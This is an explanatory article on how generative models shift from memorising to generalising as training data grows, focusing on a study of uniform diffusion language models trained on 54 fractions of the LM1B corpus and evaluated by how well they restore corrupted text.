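# From memorisation to generalisation in generative models as the training set grows, measured by recovery of corrupted samples

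## What it means for a generative model to memorise or to generalise

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a training set of examples, such as photographs or sentences, to produce more items of the same kind. When the training set is small, the model tends to memorise, which means it reproduces particular training examples rather than the patterns they share with other data. When the training set is large enough, the same model produces items that appear nowhere in it. This counts as generalisation only if the new items also fit the kind of data in question, so a model trained on English sentences would not be generalising if it produced random letters.

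Widely used generative models both memorise and generalise. Image generators sometimes output near-exact copies of training pictures, and language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) cites privacy and copyright as reasons to care about this copying, but adds that it is sometimes desirable, because a useful language model should recall facts exactly.

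### Why a low training loss is not enough

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce a training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the training set. The developer wants the model to match the data distribution, which for a model of English means all the sentences people might write, each with its own probability. Nobody has that distribution, so the developer can compute the loss only on some number K of sentences from it.

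The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a training example, averaged over the training set. If K is 1,000 and all the sentences are different, this loss is lowest, at log 1,000 or about 6.9, when the model assigns each of them a probability of 1/1,000 and every other possible sentence a probability of zero. Any probability assigned to a sentence outside the set leaves less for the sentences inside it. Pham observes that this loss, on its own, therefore rewards memorisation. Practical models generalise only because something keeps them from reaching that solution.

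The thousand-sentence model has still failed at its task, because it assigns a probability of zero to any new sentence from the same source, which makes the loss on that sentence infinite. To detect such failures, developers set some examples aside before training. These form the held-out set, or test set. Because they come from the same source as the training data, a model that has learned the source should perform about equally well on both.

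The basic unit of text is the token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and each training or held-out sequence is a string of tokens. Vocabularies are large. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) used one of 131,072 tokens, each covering about 4.2 bytes of text on average, or roughly four English letters.

### Novelty and fidelity

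*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates two properties that people often combine under the word "generalisation". Novelty is the absence of copies of training examples. Fidelity is the quality of the output and its match to the true data distribution. Generalisation requires both, since a model that generates pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and a model that copies its training examples has high fidelity but no novelty.

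The separation matters in practice because some standard image quality scores cannot detect copying, so a test for memorisation has to examine individual examples. Marion and Wu trained image models on parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and measured how far the generated images, as a group, were from the training images and from held-out ones. The two distances stayed nearly equal throughout training, even as the models went from generating new pictures to generating copies. This is probably to be expected, since the training and held-out photographs come from the same source and are very similar as groups.

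### Diffusion, first for images

Much of the evidence on memorisation comes from diffusion models. In these models, a forward process gradually adds noise to data, and a learned reverse process removes it.

For the forward process, treat a photograph as a list of numbers x₀, the colour values of its pixels, and mix in Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers from a bell curve:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

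Here ε is the noise and t is the noise level, which runs from 0 for a clean photograph to 1 for pure noise. The quantity α_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as t rises. When α_t is 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise.

Learning starts only when the developer trains a neural network to estimate the noise added to a photograph. In each round, the developer draws a photograph, a noise level and some noise at random, and feeds the mixture and the value of t to the network. The loss is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the actual noise. After many rounds, the network can make a fair estimate at every noise level.

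The reverse process starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the trained network identifies as noise, until an image is left. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) credit the success of diffusion to splitting generation into many small steps, which are far simpler to learn than one large step.

The reverse process can also start from a partly noised image. An experimenter can add some noise to a known photograph, run the reverse process from there and check whether the same photograph comes back. Comparing the results for training and held-out photographs lets the experimenter examine memorisation one example at a time.

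### Diffusion for text

Gaussian noise does not suit text because tokens are discrete, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Diffusion models for text replace tokens at random instead. At noise level t, the forward process keeps each token with probability α_t and otherwise replaces it with a draw from a fixed noise distribution. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) traces this approach to two works of 2021. Austin and colleagues introduced D3PM, a general framework that allows several kinds of replacement, and Hoogeboom and colleagues independently developed a closely related version with uniform noise.

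Two noise distributions now dominate. Masked diffusion replaces each corrupted token with the same mask symbol. Uniform diffusion replaces it with a token drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with the words "it was the best of times", an example this section also uses.

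Suppose noise corrupts the fourth word of "it was the best of times". Under masked diffusion, the network receives "it was the ___ of times" and has to fill in the blank. Under uniform diffusion, it may receive "it was the lantern of times", where the error is easy to spot, or, by chance, "it was the worst of times", where nothing looks wrong. It also has to check the other five words, since any of them might have been replaced.

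In both versions, the network takes the whole damaged sequence as input and outputs, for each position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Pham points out that this makes it a classifier. An image model learns how much noise to remove and in which direction. A text model learns only which clean token probably belongs in each position, while a fixed schedule determines how far each reverse step goes.

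The reverse steps differ between the two kinds of noise. Masked generation starts from a row of blanks and fills in some at each step. Under the common schedule α_t = 1 − t, a step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 fills each remaining blank with a probability of one in five. Once a token is filled in, it doesn't change. Uniform generation starts from a row of random tokens and can change any of them at any step, including tokens it has changed before. This is an advantage for studying memorisation because we can test whether a uniform model preserves an intact sentence or overwrites it, whereas a standard masked model preserves every intact sentence by construction.

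### How much harder is uniform noise?

The repair task is harder under uniform noise than under masking, as von Rütte and colleagues argue. If a uniform model were given a list of the positions that the noise has hit, it could ignore the tokens there and fill in the gaps, which is exactly the masked task. Removing the list cannot make the task easier, so a uniform model must do everything a masked model does and also find out which tokens are wrong.

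The argument establishes an order of difficulty but not the size of the difference. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares masked and uniform diffusion in models of one billion parameters, each trained on 96 billion tokens. Masked diffusion did much better on every measure used. But when the paper splits the uniform model's loss between clean and noisy positions, it finds that the model had learned to tell most noisy tokens from clean ones, with a loss of only about 0.15. It concludes that the uniform model had less trouble detecting wrong tokens than correcting them. The paper uses a simplified loss for the uniform model to make comparison easier, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

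These findings are compatible with the argument of von Rütte and colleagues if learning detection takes capacity and a billion parameters provide enough. They expect something similar, and found that the gap in loss between the two kinds of noise shrinks as models grow.

Uniform models can still be useful despite the added difficulty. They tend to do worse on *perplexity*, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, where lower is better. But *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, at 1.7 billion parameters, a uniform model with worse perplexity beat both masked and autoregressive models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's Gemma Diffusion, which has 26 billion parameters, is also a uniform model, according to Kuleshov and colleagues.

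### Autoregressive models

Most large language models are autoregressive rather than diffusion models. They produce text from left to right, one token at a time, choosing each token based on those before it. A text of n tokens therefore takes n sequential runs of the network, whereas a diffusion model can settle several tokens in a single step. A plain autoregressive model also never revises earlier tokens, so an early mistake stays in the text and later words cannot influence earlier ones. Because there is no damaged sequence to repair, the natural test of memorisation is to supply the beginning of a training passage and see whether the model continues it word for word.

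### Attractors and basins

The repair test is closely related to work in the physics of memory, and research on diffusion models has adopted that field's vocabulary. A marble released anywhere on an egg tray rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a hollow, and after a small nudge it rolls back. The bottom of the hollow is an attractor, a state to which repeated updates return. All the starting points from which the marble ends up there make up the basin of attraction. The wider the basin, the harder the marble can be nudged and still return.

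In a language diffusion model, the sequence of tokens corresponds to the marble and a denoising step to gravity. If a training sentence is an attractor, the model will restore it after a few of its tokens are replaced. If too many are replaced, the sequence leaves the basin and the model turns it into a different sentence. The number of tokens that can be replaced before the model fails to restore the sentence is therefore a rough measure of how wide its basin is.

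The comparison to a marble in an egg tray is imperfect, because the marble always moves to a lower height and a language diffusion model need not have any counterpart to height. Classical memory networks do have one, which physicists call energy. Pham argues that a model without an energy can still retrieve what it has stored, because retrieval needs only basins, and basins can form without an energy.

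*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to uniform diffusion models trained on increasing amounts of text. The experiment measures the change from memorisation to generalisation by finding how large the training set must be before a model can restore sequences outside it, rather than only those in it.

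Put this way, the question allows for a model that both memorises and generalises. Marion and Wu call the two incompatible in diffusion models, but the apparent disagreement comes mostly from where generation starts. They consider a model that has memorised its training set completely and generates from pure noise, so everything it generates is a copy. Pham and colleagues start close to a particular sentence, and one model may well have a basin around a training sentence and another around a sentence it never trained on.

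It is less clear whether successful repair proves that there is a basin. If "she poured the tea into a cup" loses its last word, any model with decent English has a good chance of restoring it, because "cup" is the most likely word there. Pham and colleagues concede that a high recovery rate on held-out text could come from correct prediction alone. Recovery of unseen sentences is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the language they come from, but weaker evidence that each sentence is an attractor.

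## How recovery of corrupted text is measured

Pham and colleagues (April 2026, revised later that year) test repair by counting how many of the original tokens a model restores in a damaged sequence. They applied the test to models trained on between 0.01% and 100% of LM1B, a public collection of about a billion words of English news text.

### From an intact sequence to a repaired one

For each model, Pham and colleagues drew 5,000 sequences at random from its training text and 5,000 from a test set that no model had trained on. The training sample must differ between models because a sentence that one model trained on may be new to a model trained on a smaller share of the corpus.

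They then corrupted each sequence with the forward process of uniform diffusion. According to the notes that Pham and colleagues released with their trained models, the noise schedule is log-linear, so α_t, the probability of keeping a token, is about 1 − t. The noise level t is therefore roughly the share of tokens redrawn, and t = 0.25 means about 32 redrawn tokens in a sequence of 128. A redraw occasionally produces the original token, which then doesn't count as corrupted.

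The model then runs the reverse process on the damaged sequence, down to a noise level just above zero. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025) developed this type of model in *The Diffusion Duality*, which gives the exact rule for a reverse step. At every position, the network estimates the clean token, and the rule combines this estimate with the current token and the noise levels before and after the step.

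If a position holds "lantern" at t = 0.5 and the network predicts "best" with 100% probability, the rule for the step to t = 0.4 has a 20% chance of putting in "best", a 67% chance of keeping "lantern", and a 13% chance of putting in another random token. The chance of a correction rises as the noise level falls, so the position will hold "best" at the end if the network's prediction stays the same.

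The same rule gives intact tokens considerable protection. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, an intact token to which the network assigns a probability of only 1% still survives this step about 99.9% of the time. If the network assigns it no probability, it survives 67% of the time, the same as "lantern". In held-out text, a model that has memorised a small training set may assign almost no probability to intact tokens that match nothing it has stored, and it will then overwrite them.

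### Two recovery rates

When the reverse process has finished, the experimenter compares the result with the original, position by position. Write x_j for the original token at position j and x̂_j for the token there after the repair. Let δ(x_j, x̂_j) be 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ. If M is the set of positions where the damage changed the token, and |M| is the number of those positions, the corrupted-token recovery rate is

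R = (1/|M|) · Σ_{j in M} δ(x_j, x̂_j)

The total recovery rate uses all L positions in the sequence, whether or not the damage touched them:

T = (1/L) · Σ_{j = 1 to L} δ(x_j, x̂_j)

Suppose the original is "the old ferry leaves the north harbour at six tonight", with each of the ten words as one token. Corruption replaces "old", "ferry", "north" and "six", so the model receives "the bishop copper leaves the of harbour at velvet tonight". It returns "the old ferry leaves the north harbour at nine tonight". The model has recovered three of the four corrupted tokens, so R is 75%. Nine of the ten tokens match the original, so T is 90%.

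If the model also changes two undamaged words and returns "the old ferry departs the north harbour at nine today", R is still 75%, because it measures only the damaged positions, but T falls to 70%.

The two rates are connected. If c is the share of tokens that the damage changed and k is the share of intact tokens that the model kept, then

T = (1 − c) · k + c · R

In the second version of the example, c is 0.4 and k is four out of six, which gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Total recovery can overstate how well a model repairs text. A model that returns its input unchanged has k = 1 and R = 0, so with 20% of the tokens corrupted it scores 80%. Total recovery is meaningful only in comparison with that 80%. Unlike corrupted-token recovery, it can reveal that a model damages uncorrupted text. It is also defined when no tokens are corrupted, whereas R would require a division by zero.

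### Greedy repair, stochastic repair and generation from noise

Pham and colleagues ran their models in three ways. The first works much like a classical memory network, and the next two are progressively closer to how diffusion models are ordinarily used.

In greedy repair, the model always takes the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random, so the same damaged sequence always leads to the same result. The experimenters vary the share of corrupted tokens from 10% to 100% but always set the diffusion time, which the network receives as an extra input, to t = 1. They report total recovery for this set-up.

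Setting t = 1 keeps the noise label the same however damaged the text is. But during training, t = 1 is paired with sequences of pure noise, so the network isn't trained on lightly damaged sentences with that label. A poor repair might therefore partly reflect the wrong label.

Stochastic repair restores the normal random draws and uses a single value of t to set both how many tokens are corrupted and where the reverse process begins, so the network now gets accurate information about the noise. The main results for corrupted-token recovery come from this set-up. Because it differs from greedy repair in both the randomness and the time input, a difference between their results would have been hard to interpret, but Pham and colleagues generally saw little difference.

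The most realistic set-up is generation, in which the model starts from a row of random tokens and produces a sequence. A recovery rate cannot be computed here because there is no original to recover. Pham and colleagues wanted a measure that did not require searching the training set for a copy of every generated sequence. They generated 100,000 sequences with each model and measured how certain the model was about each token, then did the same for up to 100,000 of its training sequences.

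### Conditional entropy

The measure of certainty is conditional entropy, the model's uncertainty about a token given the noisy sequence. If the network assigns probability p_k to the k-th of the K tokens in the vocabulary, then at that position

entropy = − Σ_{k = 1 to K} p_k · log p_k

Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.010 + 0.046, or about 0.06. If it gives four tokens 0.25 each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. Complete certainty gives zero. The entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies at its positions, so 128 positions like the first example would give about 7, and 128 like the second about 177.

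Pham and colleagues computed entropy at t = 0.00001, where only about one sequence of 128 tokens in 800 contains any redrawn token, so the network's input is in effect clean text. Its prediction for a token can still be uncertain, even though that token is in the input. This is because the reverse rule already takes account of the token now in a position, so the best estimate the network can contribute is one based on the other positions. In "it was the ___ of times", the other words do not fully determine the missing one.

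If a model has stored only a handful of sentences, the other words are enough to identify the sentence, so it can predict the missing word with almost no uncertainty. Near-zero entropy throughout is therefore expected when a model copies its training data, but it doesn't prove copying. Anyone who knows English can easily guess the "of" in "the best of times", and a model stuck repeating one phrase would also give its next token a very high probability. It therefore helps to examine generated and training sequences together, and to look at many sequences rather than one.

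Pham and colleagues also treat entropy as a clue to the shape of a basin, with low entropy indicating a steep-sided hollow and high entropy a flat one. Their derivation applies to continuous data, where x is a list of d numbers. It writes the probability of a clean x, given the noisy version, as e^(−E(x)) divided by a constant, so that the most probable point x* lies at the bottom of a hollow in the energy E. Close to the bottom, the energy is approximately

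E(x) ≈ E(x*) + ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*)

where the matrix H, called the Hessian, records how sharply the energy curves upwards in each direction. An energy of this form corresponds to a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve is

entropy ≈ (d/2) · log(2πe) − ½ · log det H

The determinant det H grows as the hollow becomes steeper, so the entropy falls. In one dimension, raising the curvature from 1 to 100 lowers the entropy from 1.42 to −0.88.

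None of this carries over directly to text, because curvature describes what happens when x moves a tiny distance, and tokens are discrete. The entropy of a token also can't be negative. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equivalent formula for text, but they suspect that a result of Sahoo and colleagues could help to supply one. Sahoo and colleagues represent a token as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. If we add Gaussian noise to the list and record only which number is largest, the recorded tokens follow uniform diffusion. The discrete process therefore has a continuous one behind it, but nobody has yet used this to derive a link between entropy and sharpness for text. For now, entropy measures how certain a language diffusion model is, and describing that as "sharpness" is an analogy.

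### What scores to expect

A recovery rate of 50% is hard to judge without knowing what various simple models would score.

A model that fills each corrupted position with a uniformly random token is right on average once in K attempts, where K is the vocabulary size. Pham and colleagues name the GPT-2 tokenizer in their paper, which has 50,257 tokens, but their notes on the released models give a vocabulary of 30,522. The chance score is close to zero either way, at 0.002% for the larger vocabulary and 0.003% for the smaller. A model that always answered "the" would be right for perhaps one English word in twenty.

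A pure copier, which returns whichever training sequence best matches its input, scores close to 100% on training text even when the text is heavily corrupted. At t = 0.9, about 13 of 128 tokens survive, and these tokens and their positions nearly always identify one sequence among millions. The copier's score drops sharply only when almost no tokens survive. On held-out text, it returns the wrong sequence, which matches the original only by coincidence, mostly on common words. It also overwrites most of the intact tokens, so its total recovery on held-out text can be far worse than that of a model that leaves its input unchanged.

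An ideal predictor of language assigns every sentence its exact probability and retains nothing specific to the training set. It scores the same on training and held-out text, and well below 100% on both, because language is only partly predictable. The best uniform model of Sahoo and colleagues had a perplexity of about 30 to 34 on LM1B, depending on how they prepared the text. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from 30 equally likely options. Repairing a corrupted sentence is easier than generating one from scratch because much of the sentence is still visible, but some uncertainty always remains.

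The ideal score also depends on how the model chooses its answer. Suppose one word is missing, and in that context the right word is "best" 70% of the time, "worst" 20% and "end" 10%. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly is right 70% of the time if it is greedy and always answers "best", but only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) if it draws its answer at random from the same probabilities.

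Nobody knows the ideal score for LM1B, which makes either recovery rate hard to interpret by itself. If a model restores 60% of the corrupted tokens in its training text, it may have partly memorised that text or simply be good at English. Held-out recovery helps to distinguish the two. If the same model restores 20% of the corrupted tokens in held-out text, a good part of the 60% must come from having seen those particular training sequences. If it restores 60% there too, having seen the training text gives it no measurable advantage. Since both sets come from the same source, whatever makes the text easy or hard affects both scores.

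A zero gap doesn't establish generalisation by itself, because random guessing also produces a zero gap. Held-out recovery also has to be well above what guessing would achieve. Sampling error is a minor concern, because even if we count each sequence as a single observation, chance should rarely produce a gap of more than about two percentage points between two samples of 5,000.

### Where recovery can mislead

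Good prediction alone can restore held-out text, so the hardest thing to establish is that successful repair involves a basin of attraction. Research on simpler memory networks uses a stricter standard. In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025) start a network from a pattern of +1s and −1s and measure the overlap between its final state and the original pattern, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Starting from the undamaged pattern tests whether it is stable, and starting from damaged versions tests how far its basin extends.

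Pham and colleagues used the same approach in a side experiment on small networks with patterns of 250 such values. They flipped a growing share of the values, ran each network until it stopped changing, and defined basin size as the largest share of flips at which the average overlap stayed above 0.99. An overlap of 0.99 means that one value in 200 is wrong. Recovery of held-out text is far less accurate. Their smallest language model, trained on the full corpus, restores about half of the corrupted tokens at t = 0.25, which leaves at least one token in eight different from the original.

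Pham nonetheless keeps the word "basin" for two reasons. The repaired sequence stays close to the original instead of turning into an unrelated one. A sentence also has many valid versions, so the attractor may be a flat region where the model can move between wordings without leaving. Greedy repair is consistent with this, since it leaves an undamaged test sequence unchanged but doesn't recover the exact sequence if there is any damage.

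This is a reasonable picture, but it makes the claim much harder to test. If the attractor is a region containing all the acceptable versions of a sentence, an ideal predictor of English would produce the same recovery rates. Telling the two explanations apart would require judging whether the repaired sentences still mean the same as the originals, which Pham leaves to future work.

The score also counts valid rewordings as failures, such as the sentence in which the ferry left at nine instead of six. Pham reports that when models trained on plenty of data fail to recover a token, they usually replace it with one that makes sense and fits the grammar. If a model turns "at six tonight" into "tonight at six", all three positions count as wrong although every word is there. Recovery rates therefore understate how well a generalising model writes, while a model that reproduces its training text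 exactly loses nothing. The gap between training and held-out recovery is less affected, since a model that rewords freely will do so in both sets.

Pham's related test for images is less strict. It adds noise to a picture, removes it, and accepts the result if it lies within a set distance of the original on a scale designed to reflect how similar two pictures look. The test uses 20 noisy copies of each picture and raises the noise until fewer than 80% of them pass. A text version would need a comparable scale for similarity of meaning, and its results would depend on how good that scale was.

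Recovery also doesn't measure how likely a model is to produce a sequence when it starts from pure noise, as Pham points out. At t = 0.25, the repair begins with about three quarters of the original tokens in place. A sentence could be easy to restore from there and still almost never appear in ordinary generation, because the reverse process seldom comes near it. Likewise, a low rate of copying in generated text doesn't show that the model has forgotten its training examples. The repair test is much closer to the case where someone already has most of a passage and asks a model to fill in the rest.

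Finally, an average over thousands of sequences can hide a few that the model has memorised. Suppose a model restores every corrupted token in 50 of the 5,000 training sequences, and half of those in the others. Its average is 50.5%, against 50% for held-out text, and that gap is well within sampling error. Yet those 50 sequences might be the ones that matter for privacy or copyright. The sample may also have missed other memorised sequences, since 5,000 sequences of 128 tokens make up less than a thousandth of the corpus. Recovery rates for individual sequences would be more informative. Each sequence has about 32 corrupted tokens, so one that the model restores completely would stand out. Some of these would be stock phrases that any good model can restore, and the number of held-out sequences restored completely would help estimate how many.

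## The experiment on language diffusion models trained on 54 dataset sizes

Pham and colleagues trained 162 uniform diffusion models to find out how much text a model needs before it can repair sentences it has never seen. They trained models of three sizes (Tiny, Small and Medium) on 54 different amounts of text from the LM1B news corpus. Within each model size, they varied only the training text.

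### The training sets and the models

The training sets ranged from 0.01% of the corpus, which is about 100,000 words or roughly the length of a novel, to the full billion words. According to the notes that Pham and colleagues released with the models, each set contains all the smaller ones. The 2% set, for example, contains the whole 1% set and about as much new text.

The fractions are unevenly spaced. Sixteen lie below 1%, starting at 0.01% and rising in steps of about 0.06 percentage points. Another seven run from 1% to 7% in steps of one point, and the other 31 from 10% to 100% in steps of three. Pham and colleagues added the extra points at the bottom to examine memorisation more closely. Even so, the first step multiplies the amount of text by seven, while the last increases it by about 3%.

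Every model trained for one million steps on 512 sequences per step, a total of 512 million, so smaller datasets were repeated more often. All 162 models started from the same random seed. Training used dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's internal signals at each step and usually makes exact memorisation harder.

The smallest training set can't have contained the 5,000 different sequences that the recovery test requires, because its 100,000 words make up a few thousand sentences at most. The sample for that set must have been smaller or included repeats. This matters little, because a sample that covers the whole training set has no sampling error.

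| | Tiny | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Numbers representing each token | 256 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Parameters (millions) | 23.7 | 139.3 | 384.0 |
| Of these, in the vocabulary tables (millions) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 62.5 |

The vocabulary tables, one for reading tokens in and one for predicting them, hold a list of numbers for each token and make up two thirds of Tiny's parameters. This is why Medium has 16 times as many parameters as Tiny overall but about 40 times as many in its processing layers. How the delay in larger models relates to their size depends on which ratio is used.

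### Two conflicting descriptions of the same models

The paper and the notes on the released models differ on the tokenizer, sequence length and hardware. Pham and colleagues report in the paper that they used the GPT-2 tokenizer, sequences of 128 tokens and Nvidia V100 processors. The notes list the BERT tokenizer, sequences of 1,024 tokens and the newer H100 processors. Pham repeats the paper's version in the later thesis.

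Tiny's parameter count shows that it uses BERT's tokenizer rather than GPT-2's. The model represents each token by 256 numbers and, according to the notes, keeps separate tables for input and output. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the tables alone would need 2 × 50,257 × 256 parameters, or 25.7 million, which is more than the whole model has. With BERT's 30,522 tokens, they need 15.6 million, and the eight layers account for nearly all of the remaining 8.1 million.

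The sizes of the released files confirm the parameter count. Each file stores four numbers per parameter: the current weight, a running average of it, and two values used by the training algorithm. At four bytes per number, 23.7 million parameters take up 0.38 gigabytes, which matches the Tiny files. File sizes also match the parameter counts for the other two model sizes, including Small, for which Pham's thesis gives about 135 million parameters instead of 139.3 million. The released models therefore use the BERT vocabulary. Unless the published results come from a different set of models, the paper names the wrong tokenizer.

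The number of parameters doesn't reveal the sequence length, because it is the same whether these networks read 128 tokens or 1,024. The shorter length seems more likely for the published results, since the paper and the thesis agree on it, and Pham and colleagues took their settings from Sahoo and colleagues, who developed this type of model. But the disagreement remains unresolved, and it greatly affects the estimated amount of training. Each model would have processed about 66 billion tokens at the shorter length and about 524 billion at the longer one. The choice of processor should matter much less to the results.

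### Repairing training text and new text

Models with very little training data restored corrupted training text perfectly but failed to restore held-out text. For example, Pham and colleagues tested a Medium model trained on 0.0719% of the corpus, about 700,000 words. They corrupted a training sequence at t = 0.5, which replaces about half of its tokens, and the model restored it exactly. In the same test, a Medium model trained on the full corpus kept some of the original words but changed others, producing a new sentence.

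On held-out text, the small-data models did worse than leaving the input alone. In another of the paper's examples, a Tiny model trained on the same 0.0719% of the corpus received an unseen sequence with only about a fifth of its tokens corrupted. Pham notes that the model altered every token, including the uncorrupted ones. A Tiny model trained on the full corpus left the uncorrupted tokens unchanged.

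This example comes from greedy repair, which uses a fixed noise label, but the label cannot be the main cause of the overwriting. Pham and colleagues found that models trained on small datasets also often changed intact held-out tokens in stochastic repair, where the label is correct.

As the training set grew, recovery of training text fell and recovery of held-out text rose until the two rates converged. For Tiny at t = 0.25, they converged at roughly 50% of corrupted tokens. At t = 1, where none of the original sentence remains, recovery was close to zero. Pham and colleagues report the same convergence for Small and Medium but give a figure only for Tiny. The larger models probably converge at a somewhat higher rate, since they predict text better.

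A rate of 50% is respectable for a model that has to work out the missing words, even though the small-data models score perfectly. A model that draws each answer from the correct probabilities would score 50% if each corrupted position typically had two equally likely candidates. Two is a fairly small number of candidates for unseen news text in which a quarter of the tokens have been replaced and the model is not told which ones.

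Training recovery fell to about half for the Tiny model trained on the full corpus. The model restored no more of the corrupted tokens in sentences it had trained on than in sentences it had never seen. These figures are averages, and individual sentences may still be exceptions.

This complicates one claim about the experiment. In the abstract they submitted to the ICML conference, Pham and colleagues describe a "co-existence" of factual recall and the ability to write new sentences, and Pham uses the same word in the title of the thesis chapter. Once the two rates have met, however, the models show little sign of remembering particular training examples. The intermediate fractions give better evidence of co-existence, because held-out recovery has begun to rise there and training recovery is still above it. A model in that range has learned something general about English and also retains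 something specific about its training sentences.

### Larger models change later

Pham marks the start of the transition from memorisation to generalisation as the last training fraction at which a model still recovers 100% of the corrupted tokens in its training text. This point comes later for larger models. Medium needs a significantly larger share of the corpus than Tiny before its training recovery starts to drop. Earlier studies of image diffusion models found the same pattern.

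Pham marks the transition points with dashed lines on plots, describes their placement as rough, and gives no numerical values in the text. The text examples give a lower limit for the Medium model, which still restored training text exactly when trained on 0.0719% of the corpus. All three model sizes had passed the transition when trained on the full corpus.

The effect is in the direction expected if a larger model can store more sentences. At 0.0719% of the corpus, Medium has more than 500 parameters for every word of training text, and even Tiny has about 33. At the full corpus, Medium has about 0.4 and Tiny about 0.02. These ratios don't predict where the transition should fall, but they show that each model goes from having far more parameters than words to having fewer.

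Pham and colleagues report that held-out recovery starts to improve at about the same training set size where training recovery starts to fall. This is surprising because a model could in principle have learned a good deal about English while still restoring every training sentence perfectly, in which case held-out recovery would have risen well before the transition. The rough alignment suggests that these models learned little that transferred to new text while they could still store their training sentences individually.

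### How certain the models were

Pham and colleagues computed the second measure, conditional entropy, for the tokens in the recovery test and for whole sequences that the models generated from pure noise.

In the recovery test, the tokens a model restored correctly had entropy close to zero, while those it got wrong had higher entropy, spread over a wide range. This difference was smaller in larger models.

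This is a useful consistency check, but weak evidence for basins of attraction. Any predictor with accurate confidence would produce the same pattern, whether or not it had basins of attraction. When such a predictor gives a token a probability of 0.99, it will be right 99 times in 100, so most of its correct answers will come from positions where it was nearly certain.

Many tokens kept near-zero entropy even in models trained on the full corpus, which were producing new sentences. Pham calls these tokens "micro-attractors" and suggests that they are function words such as "of", fixed grammatical patterns and common idioms, which must stay unchanged for the sentence to remain fluent. Pham leaves this as a hypothesis. Sorting the low-entropy tokens by part of speech would be an easy first test, and it could be done with the released models, without new training.

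Pham and colleagues compared the entropy of whole generated sequences with that of training sequences, illustrating the result with the Medium model at three training fractions. At the smallest fraction, entropy was close to zero for the training sequences and for many of the generated ones. At the intermediate fraction, entropy had risen for both and the two distributions had separated, with generated sequences having the higher entropy. At the full corpus, the distributions overlapped again, around a large positive value.

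Overlap occurs at both ends, so it can only be interpreted together with its level. Overlap at a level near zero suggests copying, while overlap well above zero suggests that the model treats its training sentences much like any other text.

The other two sizes fit this three-stage account less well. For Tiny and Small, Pham and colleagues report that the two distributions are already separate at small fractions and move closer as the training set grows. For Medium, they report that the distributions merge at certain fractions and later diverge, which they call "chaotic". In all three sizes the distributions are close together at the full corpus. Their behaviour is more variable when the training set is small, and the entropy of generated text would be a less dependable sign of memorisation there.

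The most obvious explanation for the gap in the middle is that the model has still memorised its training sentences, so it predicts their words with lower entropy than those of its own output. But the poor quality of the generated text may also raise the entropy. At each reverse step, a language diffusion model chooses tokens separately, given the current sequence, so it can choose two that each fit the sequence but don't fit together. If a sentence begins about a football match and ends about interest rates, the other words are a poor guide to any one word, and the entropy rises.

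Pham and colleagues found that the average gap shrinks as models get larger. This fits the second explanation fairly well, because larger models should write more coherent text. The first explanation would more naturally predict a wider gap, at least at fractions where Medium still remembers its training text and Tiny has stopped. Both probably contribute. Measuring entropy on held-out text as well would help to separate them, because people wrote both the held-out and the training text, so any difference between the two has to come from memory.

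Larger models trained on the full corpus also had lower average entropy. At that dataset size, the models recovered training and held-out text about equally well, so the lower entropy is more likely to come from better prediction than from leftover memorisation.

### Perplexity of the generated text

In the revised version of the paper, Pham and colleagues added a check that does not rely on the diffusion model's own probabilities. They took the 100,000 sequences that each model had generated and scored them with GPT-2 Large, an autoregressive language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The score is perplexity, calculated from the probability q that GPT-2 Large assigns to each token given the tokens before it:

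perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σ_{i = 1 to L} log q(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

Suppose a text has four tokens, and GPT-2 Large gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. The perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. If a nonsensical word with a probability of 0.0002 replaces the third token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 56, so a few misplaced words can greatly raise the perplexity of an otherwise ordinary sentence.

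Perplexity was very low at the smallest training fractions, rose to a peak as the fraction grew, then fell and levelled off. Larger models levelled off at a lower perplexity.

The models trained on the least data had low perplexity, which normally indicates fluent text. However, GPT-2 Large measures only how likely a text is, without access to the diffusion model's training set. If a model has memorised a few thousand news sentences and outputs one of them, it scores well because a journalist wrote the sentence. The recovery test rules out the other explanation, that the model has learned to write well from a novel's worth of text, because the same model fails to recover ordinary English sentences that were not in its training set.

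In the middle range of dataset sizes, a model can no longer copy its training text accurately and has not yet learned enough to write good sentences of its own, so its output scores badly on perplexity. With more data, the text becomes fluent again without being copied. In Marion and Wu's terms, perplexity measures fidelity but not novelty. Fidelity is high at both ends of the curve, and recovery of held-out text distinguishes them.

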